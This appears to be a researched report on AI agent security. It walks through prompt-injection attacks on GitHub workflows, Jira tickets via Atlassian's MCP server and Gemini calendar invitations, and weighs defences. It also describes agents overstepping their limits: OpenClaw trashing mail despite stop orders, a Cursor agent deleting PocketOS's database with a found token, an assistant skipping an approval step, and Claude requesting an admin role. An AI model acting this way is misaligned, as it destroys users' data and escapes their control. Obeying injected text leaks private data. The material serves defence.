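Noma published its findings with GitHub's knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Noma had suggested adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub hadn't added it and hadn't answered a reporter's questions. Callahan's *GitLost* (2026) reports that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but issued no security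 advisory. GitHub may have made the change between the two reports.

*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that there was still no confirmed attack on a real organisation in early September 2026. However, Microsoft (2026) reports similar injection attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, the instructions were in a type of comment that a browser doesn't display but a model reading the raw text receives.

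### A support ticket in an employee's agent

Jira Service Management is Atlassian's ticketing system. Customers and partners submit requests through a portal, and employees with access to internal records handle them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, Atlassian released an MCP server in May 2025 so that agents could summarise tickets, create new ones and take other actions.

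A month later, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated an attack on this arrangement in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They work for Cato Networks, which sells network security. In their demonstration, an outsider submits a ticket containing instructions, and a support engineer asks an agent running on Claude Sonnet to process it. The agent has the engineer's permissions, so it can read internal data that the outsider can't. It follows the instructions and writes some of that data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

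The attacker never connects to Atlassian's MCP server, and the engineer does nothing unusual, since summarising a ticket is one of the jobs the server was built for. The written report omits which internal records the agent copied and how often the attack worked, so it is better evidence that the route exists than of how reliable it is.

The same report outlines a longer attack that Cato didn't demonstrate. An attacker takes over a partner's email account and submits a ticket whose instructions make an employee's agent add a comment to every open Jira issue. Each comment links to a fake internal page that installs malware. An employee who would distrust a stranger's link might well click one in her own team's ticket. The attacker first uses the agent to plant these links, and steals data later.

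Cato's report doesn't mention any victims or a reply from Atlassian. Atlassian has warned customers in a general note that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions", though it isn't clear whether this was a response to Cato. Willison contrasts the attack with Atlassian's description of its server as keeping data secure and within permissions. As with Copilot, the data was exposed even though the agent stayed within its user's permissions.

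In August 2025, Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity showed that instructions arriving through Jira could also compromise Cursor, a coding agent, according to Snyk Labs (2025). A developer's agent may hold passwords and keys that a support engineer's agent doesn't.

### Calendar invitations read by Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Depending on the device, Gemini could use the owner's mail, calendar, files and smart-home appliances, and on Android it could also open other apps. The attacker needed only the owner's email address.

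In most of the tests, the researchers sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the title along with the real appointments. The instructions often told it to act only after the victim said something like "thanks". In separate tests, Gemini deleted a calendar event, switched on a boiler, opened a window and joined a Zoom call that showed the victim on video.

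The researchers used two calendar invitations to steal data. The first got Gemini to write the titles of the victim's meetings into a web address, and the second got it to open that address in the phone's browser. This sent six meeting titles to a website the researchers controlled. A similar attack through an email's subject line leaked the subject of another email. Gemini didn't need permission to send mail, because opening a web page was enough to leak the data.

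*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later paper that compares such attacks by stage, finds no reconnaissance stage in the Zoom attack. It attributes the attack's success to instructions that got the model to take on a different role. An attacker therefore doesn't have to study the victim's account first, since one invitation can work on many people who use the same assistant.

Calendar settings affect who is exposed. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the owner responds to the email. Nassi and colleagues assume most people keep the default. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. The stricter settings don't protect against a colleague or former partner whom the calendar already treats as a known sender.

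The paper rates 73% of the threats it analyses as high to critical risk, although its list puts ten of 14 (71%) in that range. These ratings are the researchers' scores for harm and ease of attack, not measured success rates.

The researchers told Google in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days, then added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions. It said all users had these protections before the research became public. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them working on its real products. The researchers ran every test on their own accounts, and their paper reports no real victims.

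### From 27 routes to 64

The GitHub attacks stayed within a single service. Willison notes that the GitHub connector alone has all three parts of his "lethal trifecta". He had worried that people would create this combination by using several MCP servers together. An agent with several connectors gives attackers many more routes into private data.

Suppose the support employee's assistant connects to GitHub, Jira and her company mail. Strangers' text can arrive in a public issue, a ticket or an email. The private data is in private repositories, internal tickets and her mailbox. The assistant can send data out in a public comment, a ticket reply or an email. An attacker needs one way in, one source of private data and one way out, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible routes. Three of them stay within one service, and the other 24 cross between services. For example, instructions in a ticket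 could make the assistant search her mailbox and post what it finds in a public GitHub comment.

The company then connects a file-sharing service, which accepts documents from outsiders, stores private ones and can share them with outside addresses. There are now four options at each step, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes. The new connector is part of 37 of them, more than the 27 that existed before. If it had only stored private data, the total would have been 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. An administrator who approves the four connectors one at a time may never consider the combinations.

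Sixty-four is an upper bound because many of these routes won't work in practice. The assistant has to read the hostile text while it has access to both the private data and the channel for sending it out. The model has to follow the instructions, and models sometimes refuse. The attacker also has to see the result. A ticket reply that goes only to the person who opened the ticket is no use to someone who attacked through a public issue or an email. In the original example, that rules out 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 routes and leaves 21, unless the attacker also opens a ticket.

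The bound also holds only if the list is complete. Someone listing the ways Gemini can send data might have included email and shared files but forgotten the browser. The count leaves out attacks that delete things or open windows. It also treats each leak as a single step, whereas in Cato's scenario the agent first plants text for someone else to read. The count is most useful for comparing designs and is little help in estimating how likely an attack is.

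### Read-only access

Restricting an agent's write access reduces the routes by which data can leave. If the file-sharing connector can't share anything, the 64 routes fall to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. If none of the four connectors can write, none of the listed routes remain. Data could still leave when the agent loads an image or a web page, so the agent's ability to load those must also be restricted.

Read-only access to private data does not stop an agent from posting that data publicly. Noma's workflow could only read the private repository, but the attacker needed no further access there. Removing the workflow's permission to comment in public would have stopped the leak.

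Cato suggests blocking tool calls that create, add or edit, or at least raising an alert, and sells a product that can do this. A block would have stopped the agent from writing internal data into the ticket. The agent could still have summarised the ticket for the engineer, but not replied to the customer, corrected a field or opened a follow-up task. The engineer could copy a drafted reply into the ticket herself, which takes a little time and gives her a chance to notice information that shouldn't be there. The protection then depends on her reading each draft before she pastes it.

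Read-only access removes most of the purpose of a workflow that runs without a person. For example, a triage agent that can't label or answer issues only produces a report. A better compromise is to let the agent choose labels from a fixed list but not write free text, since a label such as "bug" can't contain a salary or a password.

### One repository per session

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that stops an agent from using more than one repository in a session. Ordinary software enforces the rule by comparing the repository named in each tool call with the one named in earlier calls. Under this rule, the agent in Invariant's demonstration could have read the public game's issues but could not then have opened the private repositories, whatever instructions the hostile issue contained. The rule would also have stopped Noma's attack.

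A developer could still use the agent to fix a bug, write tests and submit a change within one project. But the agent couldn't update shared code and every project that depends on it in one session, or check whether a publicly reported bug also affects a private product. A search across the whole account doesn't specify a repository, so the company would have to block such searches separately.

The rule doesn't cover other services either, so an agent limited to one repository could still search the user's mailbox if it has a mail connector. A company could also limit each session to one connector, which would cut the 64 routes to four because the text, the data and the way out would all have to belong to the same service. Those four include the route Cato used, since outsiders' tickets and internal records are both in Jira. Employees also couldn't ask the assistant to read a ticket, find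 the relevant file and email a colleague in one session, and tasks like that are a large part of why companies connect several services.

A new session also has to start without memories from earlier ones. If an agent remembers text from a public repository when it later opens a private one, the separation between sessions fails. Gemini has a long-term memory called "Saved Info", and Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that put hostile instructions into it.

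### Separate agents for outside and inside text

A company can also use two agents, letting only one read strangers' text and only the other access private data. Neither agent then has everything an attacker needs, so in principle this removes all 64 routes while still letting both agents write.

Gemini already had separate agents for calendar, mail and home appliances, but separating them achieved little because strangers' text could pass freely to a model that controlled them all. Each agent kept its working text private and could not start another, but it sent its output to this central model, the orchestrator, which could start any of them. The calendar agent's output included the title of the hostile invitation, so the orchestrator received the instructions in it and called the home agent to open the window.

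Messages between the agents therefore have to be too restricted to carry instructions. For example, the outside agent could choose one of ten categories and an urgency from one to five, and ordinary software could reject anything else. The outside agent might then put a hostile ticket in the wrong category, but it couldn't pass on an instruction to search the payroll records. A free-text summary wouldn't be safe, because a model that has read hostile instructions can repeat them.

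This works well for sorting tickets but not for answering them, because the inside agent needs the customer's description and the exact error message to find the cause of a fault. A person can read the ticket and write a new question for the inside agent, but then the company saves less labour than it hoped.

GitHub offers a less strict separation that filters text by its author. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels, with code the project's maintainers have merged at the top and posts by blocked users at the bottom. A code-review agent can accept only merged content, and a documentation agent can accept text from members and collaborators. The filter runs before the model receives anything, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. With the "approved" setting, an agent wouldn't see an outsider's issue until a maintainer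 endorsed it.

A triage agent has to read outsiders' reports, so GitHub Next suggests a lower setting for it that admits previous contributors but excludes unknown first-time users. This turns away some honest bug reports. It may not stop a patient attacker, who could get a small spelling correction accepted first and then post the hostile issue. The filter also counts everything in a private repository as approved. If an employee or an automated tool copies a customer's complaint into one, the filter treats the complaint as approved even though nobody chose to trust it.

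GitHub Next is also working on a rule to limit where agents can write. An agent that has read a private repository would carry a label recording this, and software would stop it from writing anywhere that people without access to that repository can read. That would block Noma's public comment without hiding the issue from the agent. It would also block a harmless release note based on private code, unless someone approved an exception. GitHub Next says the system currently tracks these labels but doesn't enforce them, so it can't yet prevent leaks between repositories.

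For support tickets, a company could instead limit the agent's access to private data according to who wrote the ticket. An agent answering a customer would have access only to that customer's records and the public help pages. A hostile customer could then extract only information they were already entitled to see, and the agent could still answer many routine questions. It couldn't use internal engineering notes or another customer's similar case, so a person would have to handle the tickets that need those.

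## Damage without an attacker: agents that held more access than the task needed

An agent can delete the wrong things without reading a hostile message. Two such accidents became widely known in 2026. In February an agent cleared out part of a Meta researcher's inbox, and in April another deleted a small company's live database. The services carried out the requests because the credentials were valid.

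### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with a person's mail, calendar and other accounts, on a Mac mini and sent it instructions by chat. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* that the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to look at another inbox.

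Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts. She asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". That task needed only permission to read mail, but the agent could also archive and trash it, and it started to do so. One command in her screenshot, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

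Yue blames compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter summary. Her inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she says the instruction to wait was lost when it happened. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

This is plausible, but her orders to stop were among the newest text in the session, so compaction doesn't easily explain why the agent missed them. OpenClaw may have held them back until the running job finished. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and still didn't know whether she had missed one. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded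 response to a plain "stop". Yue had typed "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", so if the commenters are right, she needed to know the exact command.

The agent's own account doesn't establish whether Yue's rule was in its input during the deletions. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have answered this way even if the rule had been missing earlier.

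Reports also disagree about the damage. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts it at more than 200 emails, and the agent, in its apology, wrote of "hundreds", some of them only archived. A speaker at a trade fair in Barcelona, quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, said the agent had deleted "her entire inbox". The lower figures are better supported. It's unclear whether Yue got the messages back, but she probably could have, because Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

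### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the accident to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging (test) environment on a task that did not require access to live data.

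The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS founder Jer Crane as saying that the agent looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses attached to its services. But the token worked for everything in Railway's API, including the volumeDelete command, which deletes a storage volume (in effect a virtual disk). Crane says Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token.

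Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request deleted the live database and all the volume's backups. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, so this claim doesn't depend on Crane alone.

Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. PocketOS staff started rebuilding it from payment receipts and email logs, according to Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe*. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data from off-site disaster backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. That number may come from Crane's post, which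 he called a "30-hour timeline" and published before the recovery, so the disruption probably lasted longer.

Since then, people have argued about who is to blame. Crane faults Cursor, Railway and an industry that he says markets AI safety faster than it delivers it. The Daily WTF agrees that all-powerful tokens are a terrible idea but also criticises PocketOS for storing one with its code. A commenter in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* says other customers should be fine as long as they don't leave such a key "in a random file". Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

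PocketOS was careless with the token, but someone who creates a token to manage web addresses has little reason to suspect that it can delete a database. Railway can do more to prevent such deletions, because it can narrow its tokens for every customer at once, while customers will keep leaving keys in files. No one yet knows why the agent deleted anything. Crane published what he calls its written confession, but this is no better as evidence than OpenClaw's apology.

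### Credentials the agent could find

PocketOS never assigned the domain token to the agent, but the token was stored where the agent could read it. A company's list of approved connections for a coding agent can therefore badly understate the agent's access, which includes any working credential on the same machine.

NordLayer, which sells network security, reports a milder case of this, which it found with its monitoring product AI Scout. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a settings file containing an access token for GitLab, a service for storing code. The file also held production passwords, a token for the internal human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten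 sessions over three weeks and each time sent the contents to an outside AI service.

In one session, the assistant worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It then read all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It eventually pointed out that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

This account of an unnamed company comes from one vendor, NordLayer, which sells a product for spotting such behaviour. TechRadar doesn't report that anyone misused the passwords. The outside service was presumably the one running the assistant's model, so the exposure was much smaller than if the passwords had been published. A program that opens a settings file to get one line receives all the others too, and an AI assistant usually sends them to the model's provider. Keeping the GitLab token in its own file would have prevented the first leak, but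 not the search through the environment variables.

In NordLayer's second example, an employee wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, Atlassian's system for internal documents. The company's MCP connection appeared to block this. The employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and it did. The company had restricted the connector but not the employee's ability to create tokens.

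An agent may also take a step that nobody suggested. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, a product manager who has worked on business AI tools, describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and called the part of the system that changes permissions. Vuppala doesn't name the product or say whether the call succeeded. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how an agent can try to bypass an approval step to complete a task, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Researchers have since tested which tools agents choose when a narrower one would do.

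### Why an instruction isn't a permission

Yue's instruction to wait was text in the model's input, along with the contents of her mail and the results of earlier commands. The model had to take it into account each time it chose the next command. The instruction could fail if the software left it out of a summary, if the model gave more weight to finishing the cleanup, or if the model misread what counted as "action". The mail service never received the instruction and so couldn't enforce it.

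If the agent had held only a read-only token for that inbox, it could still have lost the instruction and issued the same commands, but the mail service would have checked each request against the token's scopes and refused it. The refusal doesn't depend on whether the model retains the instruction or interprets it correctly.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) illustrates this with a short program that adds a recovery email address to an account. Before making the change, the program checks that the signed-in person owns the account. It takes that person's identity from the login session instead of the conversation, so no chat message can change the result. The article presents the check as a defense against an attacker, but it would work just as well against an agent's own mistake.

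After the accident, OpenClaw saved Yue's rule to a memory file that survives compaction. This is worth doing because it prevents one way of losing the rule, but the rule is still an instruction, and the agent can edit the file.

Permissions limit only the credential they belong to, so a carefully restricted staging token wouldn't have protected PocketOS while a more powerful one was stored in another file. They're also too coarse to replace instructions altogether. No scope can specify which newsletters Yue wants to keep. If she wants an agent to delete mail, she has to rely on its judgement about which messages to choose, and the risk then depends on how much a bad choice can destroy.

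### Limits on destructive actions

**Read-only access** is the simplest remedy when the task is only to look and report. It would have prevented the loss of Yue's mail, and she could have applied it to that inbox alone while letting the agent archive mail in her other accounts. But people install OpenClaw to take actions for them, and Okta attributes the agent's success to its broad access. PocketOS couldn't have used a read-only coding agent either, since fixing a staging environment means changing it.

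**A separate permission to delete** suits agents that have to make changes. The permission has to specify the kind of object as well as the action. PocketOS needed its token to remove domains, so withholding every kind of deletion wouldn't have worked, but Railway could have offered a token that covered only domains. Customers are also limited to the permissions a service offers. Google's permission for changing mail covers both archiving and trashing, although permanent deletion needs a broader one. An agent with permission to tidy Yue's inbox can therefore also move everything in it to the trash.

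**A delay before deletion** gives people time to reverse an agent's mistake. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume on its website, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Agents mostly use APIs, so the delay usually didn't cover them. Railway has since applied the 48 hours to both and added an undo command. According to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, it also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

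Delaying permanent deletion is probably the best trade-off of the five remedies, because it takes almost nothing away from the agent. PocketOS would still have had an outage, but a short one. The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the loss, and one missing contract in a mailbox is much harder to notice than a missing database. The agent's token also must not let it shorten the delay or empty the trash. A delay can't undo a leak. Once NordLayer's assistant had sent the passwords out, the company could only replace them.

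**Backups outside the token's reach** saved PocketOS. The backups it knew about were deleted with the volume, but Railway's disaster copies survived because a customer's token couldn't access them. Crane was lucky that they existed. A company can get the same protection by copying its data to an account with a different provider and keeping that account's credentials off any machine where an agent works. It needs these backups as well as a delay before deletions become permanent, because restoring from a backup takes longer than undoing a deletion and loses anything newer than the last copy.

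**Human confirmation**, which Yue thought she had, works only if software outside the model enforces it. Crane complained that Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation. The usual kind, where the user types the name of the thing to be deleted, would have done little here, because an agent can type a name. Vuppala recommends that risky actions require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's own device). In his design, the system records exactly what the person saw and approved, accepts one matching request, and lets the approval expire if nobody uses it. A separate service then makes the change with a credential the agent never receives.

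For Yue's inbox, that would mean the agent lists the messages to delete, she approves the list on her phone, and the mail software trashes only those messages. Railway's own new agent also holds destructive operations for review before they run. An agent with an old all-purpose token could still skip the review by calling the API directly, so Railway also has to narrow its tokens, which it says it is working on. Approval also protects users only if they read what they approve, and people who face many such requests tend to stop reading them. A user is more likely to read one list of 200 messages carefully than 200 separate prompts, though a user in a hurry may well approve the list without reading it.

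## How connectors gained new abilities after approval, 2026

PocketOS's domain token could delete a database from the day the company created the token. An agent's access can also grow later, because a connector's developer can add tools after a customer has approved the connector. The main evidence on how often this happens is *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* by PromptArmor, which sells software that alerts companies to such changes.

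PromptArmor tracked the connectors offered in ChatGPT and Claude from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed. Developers added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already live and rewrote the descriptions of 1,127 tools. A new description can change what an agent does even if the tool's code stays the same, because the model reads the description to decide when to call the tool.

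The nine minutes in the title refer to all the connectors together. Over six weeks, that rate comes to about 6,700 changes, or an average of fewer than three per connector. Almost two-thirds of connectors had no changes, while the connector for Datadog, a monitoring service, had 310.

The 37% is a rough figure. PromptArmor counts about 1,440 connectors in early May and 2,470 at the end of June, so many of the 2,517 probably joined partway through and had less time to change. If so, 37% would understate the share among connectors that were there throughout. The figure may also be too high, because PromptArmor lists 283 connectors that "began to inject" instructions into the model's input, and this was at least partly due to a change in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT started reading the general instructions that MCP servers send when they connect, so some servers may have been sending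 the same text for months. If those 283 connectors changed in no other way, excluding them lowers the share to 26%.

These instructions can still affect where data goes. The connector for a product called Aleph now has an instruction to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor points out that the feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with.

### Dropbox: from 8 tools to 24

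The connector for Dropbox, a file-storage service, had eight tools at the start of the study, three of which could write. By the end it had 24, ten of which could write. OpenAI had marked four tools as destructive, up from none. OpenAI uses this label for actions that can delete or overwrite something, so it doesn't mean that a tool is malicious or even unusual.

Suppose an administrator approved this connector in mid-May after checking its eight tools. If the company's settings allowed tools added later, an agent that misunderstood a request in July could use them on the company's files in ways that the administrator had never considered and the administrator's notes didn't cover.

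PromptArmor also reports that the Dropbox connector's "permission scopes" went from zero to eight. Zero probably means that the connector hadn't listed its scopes, since its original tools must have had some access to people's files. Anthropic says that when a connector doesn't list any scopes, Claude requests the ones that the authorization server publishes, which may be broader than necessary. A connector that starts listing eight scopes could therefore end up with less access than before.

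Other well-known connectors also gained tools. Slack's went from 14 tools to 32, including tools to edit and delete messages. In Claude, the connector for Miro, an online whiteboard, went from five tools to 31, and the number of tools that could write rose from one to 15.

Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools to create, edit or delete content, which was a rarer change but the most serious one for security. Some of these tools could send messages outside the company. An administrator might have approved such a connector because it gave a misdirected agent no way to send data out. In the earlier example of an assistant with four connectors, a new sharing tool would raise the number of possible routes from 48 to 64, even though the company hadn't approved any new connector.

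Microsoft has made a similar change to its own Copilot. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) reports that Copilot's connectors to outside services could only read content until December 2026, and can now also create, update and delete it. Copilot asks the user before each change by default, but the user can choose "Always allow" for a tool.

The study doesn't show that anyone misused a changed connector. PromptArmor didn't measure whether agents called the new tools, how many companies had enabled them, or whether they caused any problems. The study's most worrying example of a rewritten description is a hypothetical one, in which a warning about sensitive data becomes an instruction to call the tool every time. Many real rewrites probably just help the model pick the right tool.

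Some of the changes may not have reached existing users. Fifty connectors moved to a different web address, which can change the tools they offer. But according to Anthropic, an existing connection in Claude keeps using the old address until the user removes it and adds it again.

A dishonest developer could exploit how easy these changes are. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes the "rug pull", in which a server's behaviour changes after someone has audited it. PromptArmor doesn't report finding one. Its figures show mostly ordinary product development, which is still a problem for a company that checks connectors only once, at the start.

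### When a new tool needs new consent

The account provider checks each request against the token's scopes, not against the list of tools the connector had when the user consented. A new tool therefore needs new consent only if it does something the existing grant doesn't cover.

For example, a connector might offer only a tool for archiving mail, although its Google permission also covers trashing. If the developer later adds a tool for trashing messages, it works immediately with the old token, and Google has no reason to show the user a consent screen. A tool for permanently deleting messages would require the user to approve a broader scope.

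PromptArmor's numbers suggest that most new tools, like the trashing tool, didn't require new permissions. Developers added 1,686 tools but requested only 86 new scopes. Slack's connector went from one scope to 34, the one for the finance company Brex added 16, and Dropbox's added eight. If PromptArmor counted these in the same way as its total, the three account for 57 of the 86, leaving 29 for all other connectors. One scope can cover many tools, so these counts don't show exactly how many tools needed consent.

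Even when OAuth doesn't require new consent, the company that makes the agent can hold back a new tool. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes the provider's approval, the OAuth scopes and ChatGPT's own settings as separate checks. For many connectors, an administrator can enable all new actions, only new read actions or none. But some connectors don't offer this choice, and blocking new actions doesn't affect the ones already enabled.

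OpenAI moved the actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into its Google Drive connector. In large-company and education workspaces, these actions stay off until an administrator enables them, and a Google administrator may then also have to approve updated scopes. The actions are on by default in workspaces on the Business plan, which smaller companies are more likely to use. Those companies are also less likely to have someone watching for such changes.

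OpenAI and Anthropic also review connectors differently. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer called jbrodriguez asked why a changed tool description wasn't showing up in ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT uses a reviewed snapshot of the descriptions and the tool list, so the developer had to submit a new version for review. Anthropic tells developers that they can add, change or remove tools on a listed server without resubmitting it, though it says in its directory policy that it reviews listed software initially and on an ongoing basis.

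OpenAI's approach is safer because someone can notice a strange new tool before users get it. However, the snapshot doesn't prevent changes to the software behind the tool. According to a reply in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, ChatGPT still sends calls to the developer's live server. A developer can change what "search files" does there without changing its name or description. OpenAI's reviewers also can't know whether a particular customer wants an agent that can delete its files. PromptArmor says customers rarely get a notice or a new consent request when a connector changes.

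### Other ways permissions accumulate

Agents can also end up with too much access without any change to their tools. One cause is that developers request broad scopes in case users need them later. This can happen openly, as in OpenAI's procedure for Microsoft apps, where an administrator can see some actions marked "Upcoming". ChatGPT doesn't offer these actions yet, but they are included so that the administrator can review the permissions in advance. This saves a second round of approval, but the customer may grant a permission before any feature uses it.

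Consent screens can be as coarse as the scopes themselves. Microsoft's screen has no checkbox for each permission, so an administrator has to accept or cancel the whole request, which can cover several apps. Suppose an administrator is happy to let ChatGPT read calendars but has doubts about one Teams permission. To remove it from the request, they have to return to ChatGPT and disable every action that requires it. An administrator in a hurry may well accept everything.

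Some excess access starts with a trial. A support team might connect an assistant to all its tickets and shared files for a month to see what it can do. If the trial goes well, people start relying on the assistant, and nobody wants to risk breaking it by removing permissions. If it goes badly, people may stop using the assistant without revoking its access, as Zscaler did for some weeks with Drift.

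Michael Scott is security chief at Immuta, which sells software for controlling access to data. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he says employees often keep permissions they got for a temporary project, and argues that agents shouldn't keep broad access just because they might need it again. He thinks the problem is different for agents because one agent may work for several employees with different permissions, or start another agent to do part of a job. He gives no figures, but his point about shared agents is good. If an agent needs one permission for a salesperson and another for an accountant, whoever sets it up will be tempted to give it both all the time.

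Permissions also tend to remain after a feature is removed. When a developer removes a tool from a connector, the agent can no longer call it, but the provider still has a record of the user's consent. OpenAI warns that changing the policy on new actions doesn't remove consent the provider has already recorded. A company that switches off ChatGPT's ability to edit files may still have a grant that allows editing. ChatGPT can't edit files while that setting is off, but someone who stole the token and could use it directly at the provider would bypass the setting.

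Agents may become another cause of over-broad permissions as people ask them to set up access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to provide read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check blocked it. Without the check, the excess permission might have stayed in place long after the task. This is a single incident that Anthropic chose to publish, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

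### Why people choose "always allow"

Confirmation prompts make broad access safer only if people read them. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 it was reporting 97%.

Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts, so they evidently do object to some requests. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another solution, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

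An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts.

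The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Fatigue also may not explain the whole drop, since testers who click through every prompt probably reach 50 sooner. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful in their own work for these prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. Some had written a rule that allows any command starting with the name of a programming language, such as Python. Such a rule permits more than it may appear to, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can, including deleting files.

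Connectors have a similar weakness. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Options, Not Clicks* that "Always Allow" normally covers every use of a tool, regardless of what the agent tells the tool to do. If a salesperson chooses "Always Allow" when an agent asks to email a brochure to a customer, the agent can then send any file to anyone without asking. Some software lets the user allow every future call to a whole server, which could include calls to tools that the developer adds later.

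Of 16 AI agent users questioned by Li and colleagues, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. The sample was small and recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, but the findings are consistent with those from Anthropic's much larger sample.

They also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies and found 291 cases where the agent went beyond what the user had previously approved. In one case, an agent working in one project's folder later deleted a folder in another project. Because of how the setting works, "Always Allow" would have caught none of the 291. These actions weren't necessarily harmful, since users who weren't asked may still have wanted the agent to continue.

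Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is "auto mode", in which a second model checks actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment, but caught only six of the 291 cases in the sessions that Li and colleagues replayed. The results differ because auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while Li and colleagues counted actions outside the user's earlier approval, many of which look routine. Auto mode therefore guards against obviously destructive commands better than a tired user does, but it doesn't stop an agent's effective permissions from growing.

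### What broad access buys

People put up with all this partly out of carelessness, but also because an agent that has to ask before every step can't do much while they are away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that, with the old default, users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic also reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Those people may have been more productive anyway, and a pull request can be trivial, so the real gain could be much smaller. The figure also reflects fewer interruptions, not broader scopes. Still, it would be surprising if there were no gain.

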